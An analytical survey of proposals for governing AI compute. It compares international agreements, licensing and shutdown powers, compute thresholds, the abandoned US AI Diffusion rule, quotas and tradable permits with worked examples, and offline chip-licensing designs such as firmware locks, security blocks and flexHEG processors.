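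*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an international body that would standardise a security processor for AI chips, the "flexHEG", oversee its production, and keep a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres. The paper distinguishes two kinds of comprehensive agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the processors let each party confirm that the others comply, and governments enforce the rules. In a ruleset-based agreement, the processors enforce the rules themselves, and the parties change them by sending out cryptographically signed updates. A group of approvers would have to agree to each update, either unanimously or by supermajority. Updates would expire after a time, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. The ruleset-based agreement is the most explicit of the proposals about how a limit changes, because the voting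 procedure is built into the hardware.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) is the least explicit. Its year-by-year scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and gradually raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities, pausing in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the most gifted humans. Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that other countries would join as observers with less than a real vote. In exchange for following the rules, they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth the systems produce.

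The main dispute is over how Washington and Beijing would settle disagreements. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an episode from the scenario in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators consider the work safe, but American regulators do not. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by phone until both agree to a ban. In general, nations ban a practice if most of them, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe. The critic objects that states sign agreements to narrow this sort of bargaining, and that neither government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how disputes would be resolved. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had deliberately left the structure loose, would accept a better design, and still thought case-by-case bargaining with full transparency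 would improve on the present.

The reply is fair if the alternative is no agreement at all, but it doesn't answer the objection about adoption. The critic notes that any procedure that suited one of the two powers would tend to be unacceptable to the other. Two voters who disagree can't form a majority, and a third with the deciding vote would hold more power than either is likely to concede. Scher and colleagues' Executive Council, in its initial form, would face the same deadlock.

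### Licences and reports

A chain of authority also needs someone to approve individual projects, and Aguirre leaves this largely to states. In his scheme of risk tiers, developers register systems of intermediate risk with the authority that has jurisdiction. For the riskiest permitted systems, the same authority must approve a safety and security plan before training starts. To release a model, the developer needs separate approval from national authorities wherever people can use it, so one country could license the training and another could still refuse the release.

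Scher and colleagues propose that coalition authorities approve and monitor medium-sized training runs directly. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and would also check that developers used only approved training methods. A related draft treaty in *Chip Consolidation*, from If Anyone Builds It, does not require governments to own the chips they gather into monitored sites, so companies could continue to operate large data centres with inspectors on site.

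*A Narrow Path* gives compute providers more of the work. It combines licences for developers or users with customer checks by providers, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which sorts the measures in eight proposals by function. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would also use customer checks, along with chip licences, to prevent violations. Auditors would then review supply chains and compute logs, and regulators could seize illicit chips or fine a data centre. The paper compares this with income tax, which employers withhold from wages before the tax agency audits anybody.

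The proposals also route their reports differently. In the early stages of Aguirre's plan, the company that holds the hardware reports its total computation to a national agency. According to Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, good-faith estimates every three months would be enough at first, with cryptographic proof replacing them later. Once the international agency exists, the company reports to both agencies. In the last stage, the hardware sends its usage figures directly to the international agency as well as to the company. Each step makes the international tier less dependent on what a national regulator chooses to pass on, which is useful if the regulator has reasons to protect a domestic company.

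Under Plan A, information about AI compute reaches the rival government and the public as well as the national regulator. Chip factories, buyers and data centres all register with their government and submit to inspection, and a buyer needs further permission to resell. The chips go to licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other power's auditors can also inspect. Any site that trains AI has to enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. Companies must also publish their algorithms, and according to *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a Consortium of governments then decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A national regulator that hid a violation would therefore have to hide it from both the rival state and its own public. The arrangement covers only chips that the two governments know about. Alexander, citing the AI Futures Project,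 puts these at 98.5% of all existing chips.

### The power to halt work

Under Aguirre's proposal, any cluster capable of more than 10^18 FLOP/s, about 1,000 H100s at peak speed, would need permission that expires and must be regularly renewed by a remote "governor". The governor would receive usage data along with requests for more computation, and would grant a set amount of training or inference at a time. Smaller grants would allow the governor to stop a model sooner.

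In Scher and colleagues' agreement, inspectors and monitoring equipment are already at the site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, under the draft treaty, chips must be switched off if this monitoring cannot establish what they are doing, and the authorities keep checking that they stay off. If a state openly defies the agreement, members would start with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt its AI development by other means.

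Under Plan A, either the United States or China could halt the chips in all licensed data centres at any time, first with crude kill switches and later through cryptographic software. The critic describes the result as mutual vulnerability, in which a government can disable its rival's compute if it is willing to lose its own. The precedent is nuclear deterrence, but radar can detect missiles in flight, while a dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree with one another. A government might also halt the chips for reasons unrelated to AI danger. The critic argues that Beijing could gain from a shutdown if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's.

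Aarne and Petrie treat discretionary powers of this kind as a possible supplement to their agreements. They worry that one bloc could design a flaw into the other's chips and later exploit the operating-licence mechanism to restrict them. One remedy is to put two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. This would protect against a hidden flaw, but it would also seem to let either bloc lock a device by making its own processor produce a different output.

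### How the limits compare

Four of these proposals give numerical limits, which Koopmanschap and Barten have collected. The table follows their list, but where their description of a lower threshold differs from the original proposal's, it uses the original wording.

| Proposal | Prohibited above | Permission, monitoring or registration above |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP; 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP (registration); 10^18 FLOP/s (regular permission) |
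| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP; 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP; 10^17 FLOP/s (licence) |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (approval and monitoring); 16 H100-equivalents (monitored site) |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | no figure |

Two entries are less settled than they look. Koopmanschap and Barten class Aguirre's lower thresholds as a licensing regime, but at 10^25 FLOP his example only requires a developer to enter the run in a database. They also list 10^25 FLOP as a strict limit in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Its text cites the figure as an example from other regulatory proposals, an "initial ceiling" that triggers closer scrutiny when a developer crosses it, which could mean a ban or a review. (Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the stricter reading may well be the intended one.)

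The thresholds for prohibition differ by a factor of a thousand. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, took 40 times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow for a new model, but only a twenty-fifth of what Aguirre or *A Narrow Path* would allow. The limits differ because Scher and colleagues want to stop the frontier from advancing while letting people keep using existing models, whereas Aguirre's cap leaves room for larger ones. Even caps with the same number could set different limits, since Aguirre's count includes the compute behind a model's teachers and ancestors.

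The hardware thresholds determine how many sites the lower tiers would have to supervise. Measured in H100s at peak speed, Aguirre would require regular permission at about 1,000 chips, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence at about 100, and Scher and colleagues would limit unmonitored sites to 16. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, roughly the draw of 100. Most do not specialise in AI, but a regulator that licensed every AI cluster of 100 chips or more would probably need far more staff or intermediaries than one that dealt only with the largest sites.

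Scher and colleagues' thresholds also leave a small gap. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second, so an unmonitored owner could pass 10^22 FLOP, the point at which a run needs approval, in about 18 days. Reaching the prohibited 10^24 FLOP would take the same machines about five years. The 16-chip limit is therefore a strong barrier to a banned run on a single site, but it doesn't prevent an unapproved medium-sized one.

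Plan A and the flexHEG agreements don't fit in the table because neither sets fixed limits. Plan A's ceiling on capabilities can be changed by agreement, and the flexHEG processors could enforce whatever limits the parties chose.

### Quotas or enforcement only

Aguirre, *A Narrow Path*, and Scher and colleagues propose delegating only enforcement. A verification-based flexHEG agreement would do the same, and a ruleset-based one would leave states with even less to do because the chips apply the rule. Aguirre's governor hands out compute in measured amounts, but only to the user of the chips, who has no right to divide the amount and pass it on.

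*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* lists "compute usage quotas" and chip production quotas among the rules a government might set. Its general framework does not specify who would hold the usage quotas or whether the holders could subdivide them.

Plan A comes closest to delegating quotas. Countries of middling power would receive a share of compute as a condition of joining, and a permit market would also distribute compute. According to the critic, the plan also caps inference worldwide at 100,000 H100-equivalents for consumer services that keep no record of what users type, 100 million for services with partial guarantees of this kind, and 100 billion for the rest. The smallest cap is about 0.5% of the chips manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025. A worldwide cap has to be divided somehow, but neither Alexander nor the critic describes a right for states to delegate parts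 of their share to further tiers.

Koopmanschap and Barten's survey confirms how rare the idea is. They sort the measures in eight proposals into 34 categories, from satellite surveillance to licences for developers. None is a quota that its holder may subdivide. Caps on chip production come closest because they limit the total supply, but they do not determine who gets the chips.

The reason is probably that most of these plans are meant to prevent particular models. A cap of 10^27 FLOP per model doesn't require dividing compute among companies, because one company's training run doesn't reduce what another may use, and total compute can still grow with every new data centre. Quotas become necessary only when an authority limits the total or promises members a share of it, as Plan A does. A country that joined to get its share would want to know beforehand whether it could divide the compute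 among its own companies or lend it to a neighbour, and whether it would lose any it left unused.

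## Dividing a limited supply: quotas, auctions and tradable permits

An authority that limits the total amount of compute must decide who gets it. It can assign shares by rule, sell permits at auction, or give permits away and let the holders trade them. The United States wrote a detailed system of assigned shares in January 2025 and dropped it before anyone had to comply. Tradable permits for compute exist only in proposals, but governments have used such permits to limit air pollution for decades, and economists have worked out when it matters who gets them first.

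### Three groups of countries

The American system was the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion rule. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Department of Commerce. The Bureau's earlier rules had kept advanced chips from China and some other countries. The new rule required a licence to export them anywhere in the world, with exceptions. It also controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with 10^26 operations or more. The motive was commercial as well as military. In the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Biden administration called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails."

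The rule sorted foreign buyers by country:

- Eighteen allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies with headquarters there could generally buy without a licence. They had to certify that they would not pass the chips to companies outside the group, or rent such companies enough compute to train a controlled model.
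- Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau would normally refuse a licence.
- All other countries, among them India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland. The Bureau would normally grant licences until the country reached a cap, and refuse them after that.

The cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. The H100 has a dense 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or roughly 15,830. (8-bit arithmetic gives the same result.) The cap therefore allowed each country about 49,900 H100s, less than twice the 29,000 needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run in 100 days.

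Every country in the capped group had the same cap, so India, with about 1.4 billion people, would have had the same cap as Estonia, with about 1.4 million. A government could have its cap raised by up to 100% if it gave the United States security assurances. The cap did not depend on population or need, which made it simple to administer but hard to defend as fair.

A government also could not choose who used its country's share. Each company applied to the Bureau with a purchase order for the chips it wanted, and companies drew on the cap until nothing was left. A licence normally lapsed after a year, which would have discouraged companies from reserving chips they did not need yet. But the order in which companies apply has little to do with how well they would use the chips. A company that applied in the first month could have used up the cap before a university that took two years to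 raise money was ready to apply.

### Authorisations for companies

Large buyers could avoid the country caps by obtaining one of two kinds of "validated end user" authorisation. The Bureau would review a company's cybersecurity, staff, ownership and supply chain, then let it import chips without a licence for each order.

A universal authorisation was for companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the eighteen partner countries. It let them build data centres in any country outside the embargoed group, but they could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the partner countries, and no more than 7% in any one of the remaining countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. For example, an American company with a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home. It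 could have put up to 250,000 in countries such as India and Brazil, but no more than 70,000 in each, so it would have needed at least four such countries to place all 250,000.

A national authorisation was open to companies from the capped countries too, and gave each company an allowance in each country where it operated. The Bureau set the allowance about a year behind the size of cluster that it expected the most advanced models to need. The amounts look less arbitrary in H100s than in TPP:

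| Limit | TPP | H100s (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with full security increase | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National authorisation, per company and country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
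| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Chips that went to validated companies did not count towards the country cap, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms. A country with two nationally authorised companies could thus have hosted 640,000 H100s for them by 2027, nearly 13 times its cap. Despite its name, the country cap limited only companies that the Bureau had not vetted. Its main effect would probably have been to push large buyers into vetting, which was one of the Bureau's stated purposes.

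The percentage limits would have been harder to track than the fixed ones, because they depended on all the chips owned by a company, its parent and its subsidiaries. If the American company with 70,000 chips in Brazil scrapped 100,000 old ones at home, its Brazilian share would rise from 7% to 7.8%, even though it had sent no more chips abroad. The rule forbade a company to "transfer or install" more than 7%, so the company may not have broken it, but it could not have added another chip in Brazil. The limits could also be wasteful, because a company that found cheap power in one country would have had to spread its data centres over several.

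### Reports, gaps and the end of the rule

The reporting duties grew with the size of the purchase. A buyer using the exception for small orders had to certify that it was still within its annual limit, and the exporter had to send the certificate to the Bureau within 30 days of shipment. The exporter also had to report shipments above 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s. A buyer in a partner country had to make its certification regardless of how much it bought, but the seller sent it to the Bureau only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. Companies that imported chips to make or store equipment had to keep records of the chips entering and leaving each site and update them at least every six months. A universally authorised company had to give 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre.

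The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to use licence applications to keep a running total for each country and publish it online, which would have made the scheme easier to follow from outside than most. But the total covered only licensed chips. Thirty buyers, each using the small-order exception in full, could have imported about 51,000 H100s into one country in a year. This is more than the country's cap for all three years, and none of these chips would have appeared in the published total. The records also described where chips went but included little about what their owners computed with them.

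The Trump administration abandoned the rule shortly before 15 May 2025, the deadline for companies to comply with most of it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the Bureau told its officials not to enforce the requirements and promised a formal notice of rescission and a replacement. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as defunct. The rule is still useful as a detailed design, and it shows that a government with export powers can write chip quotas into law. It provides no evidence about evasion or about whether companies would have accepted the vetting.

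### A quota tied to American sales

In January 2026 the United States adopted a different sort of quota for China. The Bureau had presumed that it should refuse licences for advanced chips, but it would now consider applications case by case for chips up to roughly the level of NVIDIA's H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. A seller's exports of a chip to China could not exceed half its shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States, again measured in TPP. The seller also had to check its customers and show that they checked their own customers.

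If a company sold 600,000 H200s in the United States, it could sell up to 300,000 in China, six times what the Diffusion rule would have allowed unvetted buyers in a capped country over three years. This kind of limit rises with American demand, so it does not fix total exports. It protects the American lead in relative terms, which is a different aim from capping the world's compute. The seller also chooses among Chinese buyers, subject to the Bureau's approval, so the chips are likely to go to those who pay most.

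Both numbers in the ratio come from the seller's own books, so the limit is easy to calculate. But a chip sold in the United States raises the permitted exports even if its buyer later moves it abroad. The Bureau would need to track American sales as well as Chinese ones to verify the ratio.

### When the first holder does not matter

Under both of these American rules, a company that has more chips than it needs cannot simply pass part of its quota to a company that has too few. A market in permits would allow such transfers. David Montgomery proved in *Markets in Licenses and Efficient Pollution Control Programs* (1972) that if firms trade competitively and trading costs nothing, they meet the limit at the lowest total cost, and the permits end up with the same users however the authority first distributed them. Robert Hahn and Robert Stavins call this second result the independence property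 in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance* (2011).

Suppose an authority issues 100 permits, each for one unit of compute, and only two firms want them. One more unit is worth $200 million to Firm A and $160 million to Firm B, minus $1 million for every unit the firm already holds. If each firm starts with 50 permits, one more is worth $150 million to A and $110 million to B. Both gain if B sells one to A at a price in between. They keep trading until A has 70 and B has 30, when one more permit is worth $130 million to either firm. The 20 trades create $400 million of additional value.

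If B starts with all 100 permits, A buys 70 of them at $130 million each and pays $9.1 billion. If A starts with all 100, it sells 30 and receives $3.9 billion. A ends up with 70 permits and B with 30 in both cases, so the initial allocation determines which firm becomes richer but not how much compute each one uses.

Tradable permits are politically appealing in large part because legislators can hand them out according to their idea of fairness, or to win over opponents, and leave efficiency to the market. With fixed quotas, the legislators' initial allocation also has to be efficient.

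### What a trading cost changes

Trading permits is usually costly because firms have to find each other, negotiate, and satisfy whoever monitors the transfers. In *Transaction Costs and Tradeable Permits* (1995), Stavins showed that these costs reduce the amount of trading and can make the final use of permits depend on the first allocation. The effect of the first allocation depends on whether the cost of each additional trade is constant, falling or rising.

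For the two firms, this gives the final holdings below, with A's permits listed before B's. In the third column, trading costs $10 million per permit. In the fourth, a deal of any size costs $500 million. In the last, trading the first permit costs $1 million, the second $2 million, and so on.

| First allocation | No cost | $10 million per permit | $500 million per deal | Rising cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
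| 50 and 50 | 70 and 30 | 65 and 35 | 50 and 50 | 63 and 37 |
| 0 and 100 | 70 and 30 | 65 and 35 | 70 and 30 | 47 and 53 |
| 100 and 0 | 70 and 30 | 75 and 25 | 70 and 30 | 80 and 20 |

With a constant cost per permit, the firms stop trading when one more permit is worth only $10 million more to the buyer than to the seller. From an equal start, they trade 15 permits instead of 20. They pay $150 million in trading costs and lose another $25 million from the trades they no longer make, so the gain falls from $400 million to $225 million. A ends with 65 permits in both of the first two rows, where it starts with too few, and with 75 if it starts with too many. The exact starting allocation still doesn't matter much, as long as the trade runs in the same direction.

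With the single large cost, the firms don't trade at all from an equal start, because the possible gain is only $400 million. If B starts with all the permits, the possible gain is $4.9 billion, which easily justifies the cost of the deal, and the permits reach their most valuable use. Starting with the worse allocation therefore leads to a better final one. With a rising cost, by contrast, a first allocation further from 70 and 30 leaves the final one further away too.

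A government might well have to review the buyer's security before each transfer of compute permits. The review would take about as much work for 100 chips as for 100,000, so small improvements in the allocation would often not be worth the trouble. If the review office had too few staff, each additional transfer would also lengthen the queue. A designer who expects either problem should try to get the first allocation approximately right instead of relying on trade to correct it.

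Hahn and Stavins list other conditions that can break the independence property, including market power, uncertainty and allocations that depend on what a firm does later. Market power is an obvious worry for compute because five companies own 71% of it. An AI developer might refuse to sell a permit, even at a good price, to a rival that would use it to compete. Montgomery's result is even weaker between states, since neither the US nor the Chinese government would sell its permits merely because the other country's companies had a more profitable use for them. The result is therefore a reasonable guide to a market among many firms within one country, but not to bargaining over national shares.

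### Free allowances for inference

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes the most explicit design for trading. Its cap has a narrower purpose than most limits on compute, addressing energy use and the dominance of a few large companies. The cap would apply only to inference for consumers, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that limiting training would harm research. Each year a governing body would give "AI Allowances", denominated in power, to every company above a computation threshold. Companies could sell allowances, buy them or save them for later years, and would pay a heavy penalty for exceeding their total.

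Bornstein and Bedi discuss two ways to give allowances away. Under "grandfathering", a company receives a fraction of its historical use. If H is its use in some past period and γ is a number below 1, its allowance is

A = γ × H

A company with no history gets nothing under this formula, which is a serious defect for anyone who wants to help newcomers. They choose "benchmarking" instead:

A = O × B × C

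O is the company's output, measured as the number of FLOP it uses. B is the benchmark, the power that a reasonably efficient company would need per FLOP. C is an assistance factor, normally 1, that the governing body can change to favour or punish a company. If the company actually needs E per FLOP, its allowance A covers F = A ÷ E operations.

For example, suppose the benchmark is 2 trillionths of a joule per FLOP. (Bornstein and Bedi write "watts per FLOP", but the formula needs energy per operation.) A company that performs 10^26 FLOP of inference in a year would receive allowances for 2 × 10^14 joules, about 56 gigawatt-hours. If its own chips need only 1.6 trillionths of a joule per FLOP, the allowances cover 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP and the company can sell the surplus. If they need 2.5 trillionths, the allowances cover 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the company has to buy more allowances or perform less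 inference.

The evidence that this would reduce computation is a theoretical model, with no data behind it. A company in the model chooses x, the number of FLOP it uses, and y, the number it sells. More computation lowers the model's error, which is x^(−k), but each FLOP costs a. Permits trade at a price b per FLOP. The company maximises

−x^(−k) − ax + by, with x + y no greater than F

Without the scheme, the best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). With it, the best choice is x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)), which is always smaller because a company can no longer sell the FLOPs it uses. If k is 1 and both a and b are 0.01, use falls 29%, from 10 units to 7.07. Bornstein and Bedi also find that a company with a large enough allowance is better off under the scheme. In this example, the allowance must exceed about 8.3 units.

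Not every company can gain this way. The model takes the permit price as given, but every unit sold needs a buyer. If all companies were alike and each received 8.3 units, all of them would want to sell 1.2, so the price would fall. At a price of 0.01, the market balances only if each company gets 7.07 units, which leaves all of them worse off than without the scheme. The model leaves out the benefit of lower emissions, which might justify this loss. Efficient companies could still gain at the expense of wasteful ones, as Bornstein and Bedi intend.

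More damagingly, the model treats F as fixed, while the benchmarking formula makes it grow with the company's own use. Each additional FLOP uses up one permit but adds B × C ÷ E permits to the company's next allocation. If the company is exactly as efficient as the benchmark and C is 1, the two cancel out and it has no reason to compute less. A company more efficient than the benchmark would even have a reason to compute more. Averaging output over two years, as the European Union's emissions system does, delays the reward without removing it. Hahn and Stavins warn about this kind of conditional allocation. The sum of the allowances also rises with total output, so the governing body would have to scale down everybody's share to keep to a fixed cap.

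Measuring output in FLOP also favours the wrong kind of efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi admire DeepSeek for finding ways to run good models with less computation. Yet under their definition, a developer that produced the same answers with half the FLOP would have half the output and receive half the allowance. Measuring output in answers or users served would reward such savings, but a regulator would then have to decide how to weigh short replies against long reports.

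Grandfathering from a fixed past period avoids rewarding current use, since a company can't change its past use. In this respect it is more efficient than allocation based on current use, but it is less fair and would strengthen the position of companies that already have the most compute.

Tracking would be difficult under either formula. Only inference would use up an allowance, and electricity meters can measure a data centre's total power but not the share that goes to inference. A company short of allowances would have good reason to classify its inference as research.

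### Free allocation or auction

Bornstein and Bedi want free allowances because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to pay. They call this risk "AI leakage", after the "carbon leakage" that worries designers of emissions systems. The argument has some merit for a single country, but a free allowance gives a company a reason to stay only if the company would lose it by moving its data centres abroad, instead of still being able to sell it. Leakage matters much less under an international cap that covers all the places with enough power and chips.

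Free allocation also costs the public money. In the example of the two firms, an auction would sell the 100 permits for $130 million each and raise $13 billion. If the authority gives the permits away, the firms keep that money. Each firm uses the same amount of compute either way, as long as trading is free.

When trading is costly, an auction has a further advantage. The firms bid according to what the permits are worth to them, so A buys 70 and B buys 30 from the start, and neither has to trade afterwards. The authority runs one auction instead of reviewing many private deals, though it would still have to vet the bidders. The main drawback is that bids depend on how much money a bidder has as well as on need. A university or a small company may have an excellent use for compute and still lose to a rich competitor, so an authority that cares about access would have to reserve some permits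 or subsidise some bidders.

### Plan A's permits to build

An auction is near the centre of economic policy in Plan A, the scenario in *AI 2040*. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the policy's main terms. Countries cap their total production of robots and compute and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones. Companies bid for permits to build within the cap and can trade them freely afterwards. The state pays out the revenue to everyone as a "Citizen's Dividend".

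In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary, so the dividend would have to replace wages for most people.

Growiec and colleagues compare the scheme with other ways to spread the gains from AI that can replace all human labour. In their framework, output comes from physical capital, including chips and robots, combined with thinking by humans or AI. Once AI can do all the thinking and can be copied onto any machine, machines become the scarce input, and their owners' share of income approaches 100%. Capital is distributed far more unequally than the ability to work, so incomes become much more unequal unless the state intervenes.

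Growiec and colleagues conclude that Plan A's permits are equivalent to a tax on compute and robots combined with a universal basic income. Suppose one person owns machines that earn $100 and another owns nothing. If the owner pays $40 for permits and the state splits this sum equally between them, they end up with $80 and $20. The income gap shrinks from $100 to $60, but one person still owns all the machines. Giving everybody shares in the machines, which Growiec and colleagues call universal basic capital, would reduce inequality of ownership as well. They also suspect that owners who keep the capital would lobby to make the payments grow more slowly than their profits.

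They do see one advantage over an ordinary capital tax. A company has to buy the permit before it builds, so it can't install the machines first and then hide the income or move it abroad, provided the government watches the economic zones closely. Permits for physical machines should also raise money for longer than a tax on AI-generated text, because in their framework the share of income going to AI software shrinks towards zero while the share going to hardware grows. This assumes that hardware remains the bottleneck and that humans stay in control.

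A permit to build is only roughly equivalent to a tax on capital, because the tax would also apply to existing chips. The owners of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would pay nothing for permits, and a cap on new chips would make their old ones more valuable. The dividend could also shrink over time if permits last forever and the cap stops rising, because the state would have few new permits to sell even while the chips kept generating income. Permits that expire and go back to auction would give the state a steadier income and make companies pay for chips they already had. Growiec and colleagues' framework covers inequality within one population, so it doesn't settle how countries would divide the revenue.

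Plan A has the simplest unit to track of the three designs. An inspector counts permits against chips as they leave a small number of factories, and does not need to know whether a chip will train models or run them. Tracking is weakest for consumer hardware, which Plan A would leave outside the permit system at first, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If production of consumer chips seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, one buyer might be able to collect a dangerous amount unnoticed. Governments could then extend the permits to these chips, have manufacturers redesign them so that they cannot train AI, or require permits only for chips without the new design.

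### Why compute is harder to trade than carbon

An authority that wants to slow global warming can let firms trade emission permits freely, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever factory emits it. The danger from a unit of compute depends much more on how it is used. A hundred units in one training run pose a different risk from a hundred units spread over a hundred hospitals.

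In the example, free trade moves Firm A from 50 units to 70. Suppose that a model trained with more than 60 units would be dangerous. An equal quota without trading would have prevented A from training one, at a cost of $400 million in lost value, whereas the efficient market makes it possible. The price of $130 million reflects what A would pay for another unit, but not the risk to everybody else. Auctions have the same flaw, since the highest bidder may well be the company planning the largest model.

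Montgomery analysed a similar problem in pollution. Some pollutants harm the people near the source, so trading can lower the total while making one town's air worse. One of his systems uses separate licences for the pollution at each location. Similarly, a compute authority could issue one kind of permit for ordinary work and another for very large training runs. Alternatively, it could issue a single kind and cap each run, as it would also need to do under fixed quotas. Separate permits would create smaller markets with fewer traders, where each company has more power over the price. A cap on each run would keep a single market, but the authority would have to know how firms use their chips as well as how many permits they hold.

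## Licences that the chip itself enforces

Quotas and permits do not physically prevent anyone from using a chip, so the authority that issues them has to find violations afterwards, with inspectors and records. Under offline licensing, the chip itself would stop or slow down unless it held a valid licence, which it could check without a network connection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) turned earlier outlines of this idea into a detailed design. Offline licensing has not yet been implemented for AI chips, although Ansari mentions a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra processor features for customers with a licence.

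The chip has to stop by default because an authority cannot rely on sending it a stop signal. A smuggler may have moved the chip to an unknown building with no internet connection.

### From a random number to an allowance

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a cycle that runs as follows:

1. The chip generates a random number for one-time use, called a nonce.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to the issuer of licences.
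3. If the issuer approves, it signs a short message that contains the nonce and a stated amount of work. This message is the licence.
4. The chip checks the signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it generated.
5. The chip adds the stated amount to its allowance and subtracts from the allowance as it works.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until another licence arrives.

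The issuer signs licences with a private key that it keeps, and the chip stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but not produce them. Reading out everything on the chip would therefore not help anyone forge a licence. The nonce prevents the owner from using a licence twice, since the next cycle has a different nonce. With 128-bit nonces, the chance that a new one matches any of 36 trillion earlier ones is about 10^−25.

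In this design the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, so a stolen chip becomes useless once the thief unplugs it. The drawback is that honest owners also need a new licence after every restart.

### Three designs

Petrie's 2024 version needs only new firmware, the built-in code that operates a device. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, which must be higher than any the chip has used before. It allows a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Petrie's example of 10^15 cycles would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip must be able to reject altered or outdated firmware and must have some memory that its owner can't rewrite. NVIDIA's documentation suggests that the H100 has these features.

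That memory may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence permanently used up one bit and the chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. Where memory is too scarce, Petrie would have the chip request permission with random data instead, which is essentially the nonce method. He estimated in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

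Firmware checks the licence in one place, so an attacker who defeats that check controls the chip. The embedded design therefore repeats the check in thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block verifies its own licence and controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 tight once designers add protection against interference. Blocks twice that size would still use only 1% of the chip's transistors, so the harder task is probably persuading a manufacturer to work thousands of them into its layout.

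The third design, the flexHEG, puts the licence check in a separate "guarantee processor", which shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and can inspect data going in and out (Petrie and Aarne 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Unlike the other two designs, it could apply rules about particular kinds of work. Its licences can also specify a minimum firmware version, which forces owners to install new rules. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests an update about every three months, and a chip that was not updated in time would stop working.

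A processor that handles all of a chip's traffic could slow the chip down. Ansari calls this slowdown an open engineering question. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that one source of it, encrypting the fast links between neighbouring chips, would take about 3% of an H100's computing power.

| | Firmware | Security blocks | flexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the check | the chip's existing control code | thousands of circuits within the chip | separate processor in an enclosure |
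| New hardware | none on suitable chips | a new chip design | a new design or an add-on, plus the enclosure |
| What it can limit | running time | amount of work | amount and kind of work |
| Main weakness | one check to defeat | hard to change after manufacture | one processor to defeat; may slow the chip |
| Proponents' timetable | within a year (estimate from 2024) | a coming chip generation | large-scale use by 2027 (goal) |

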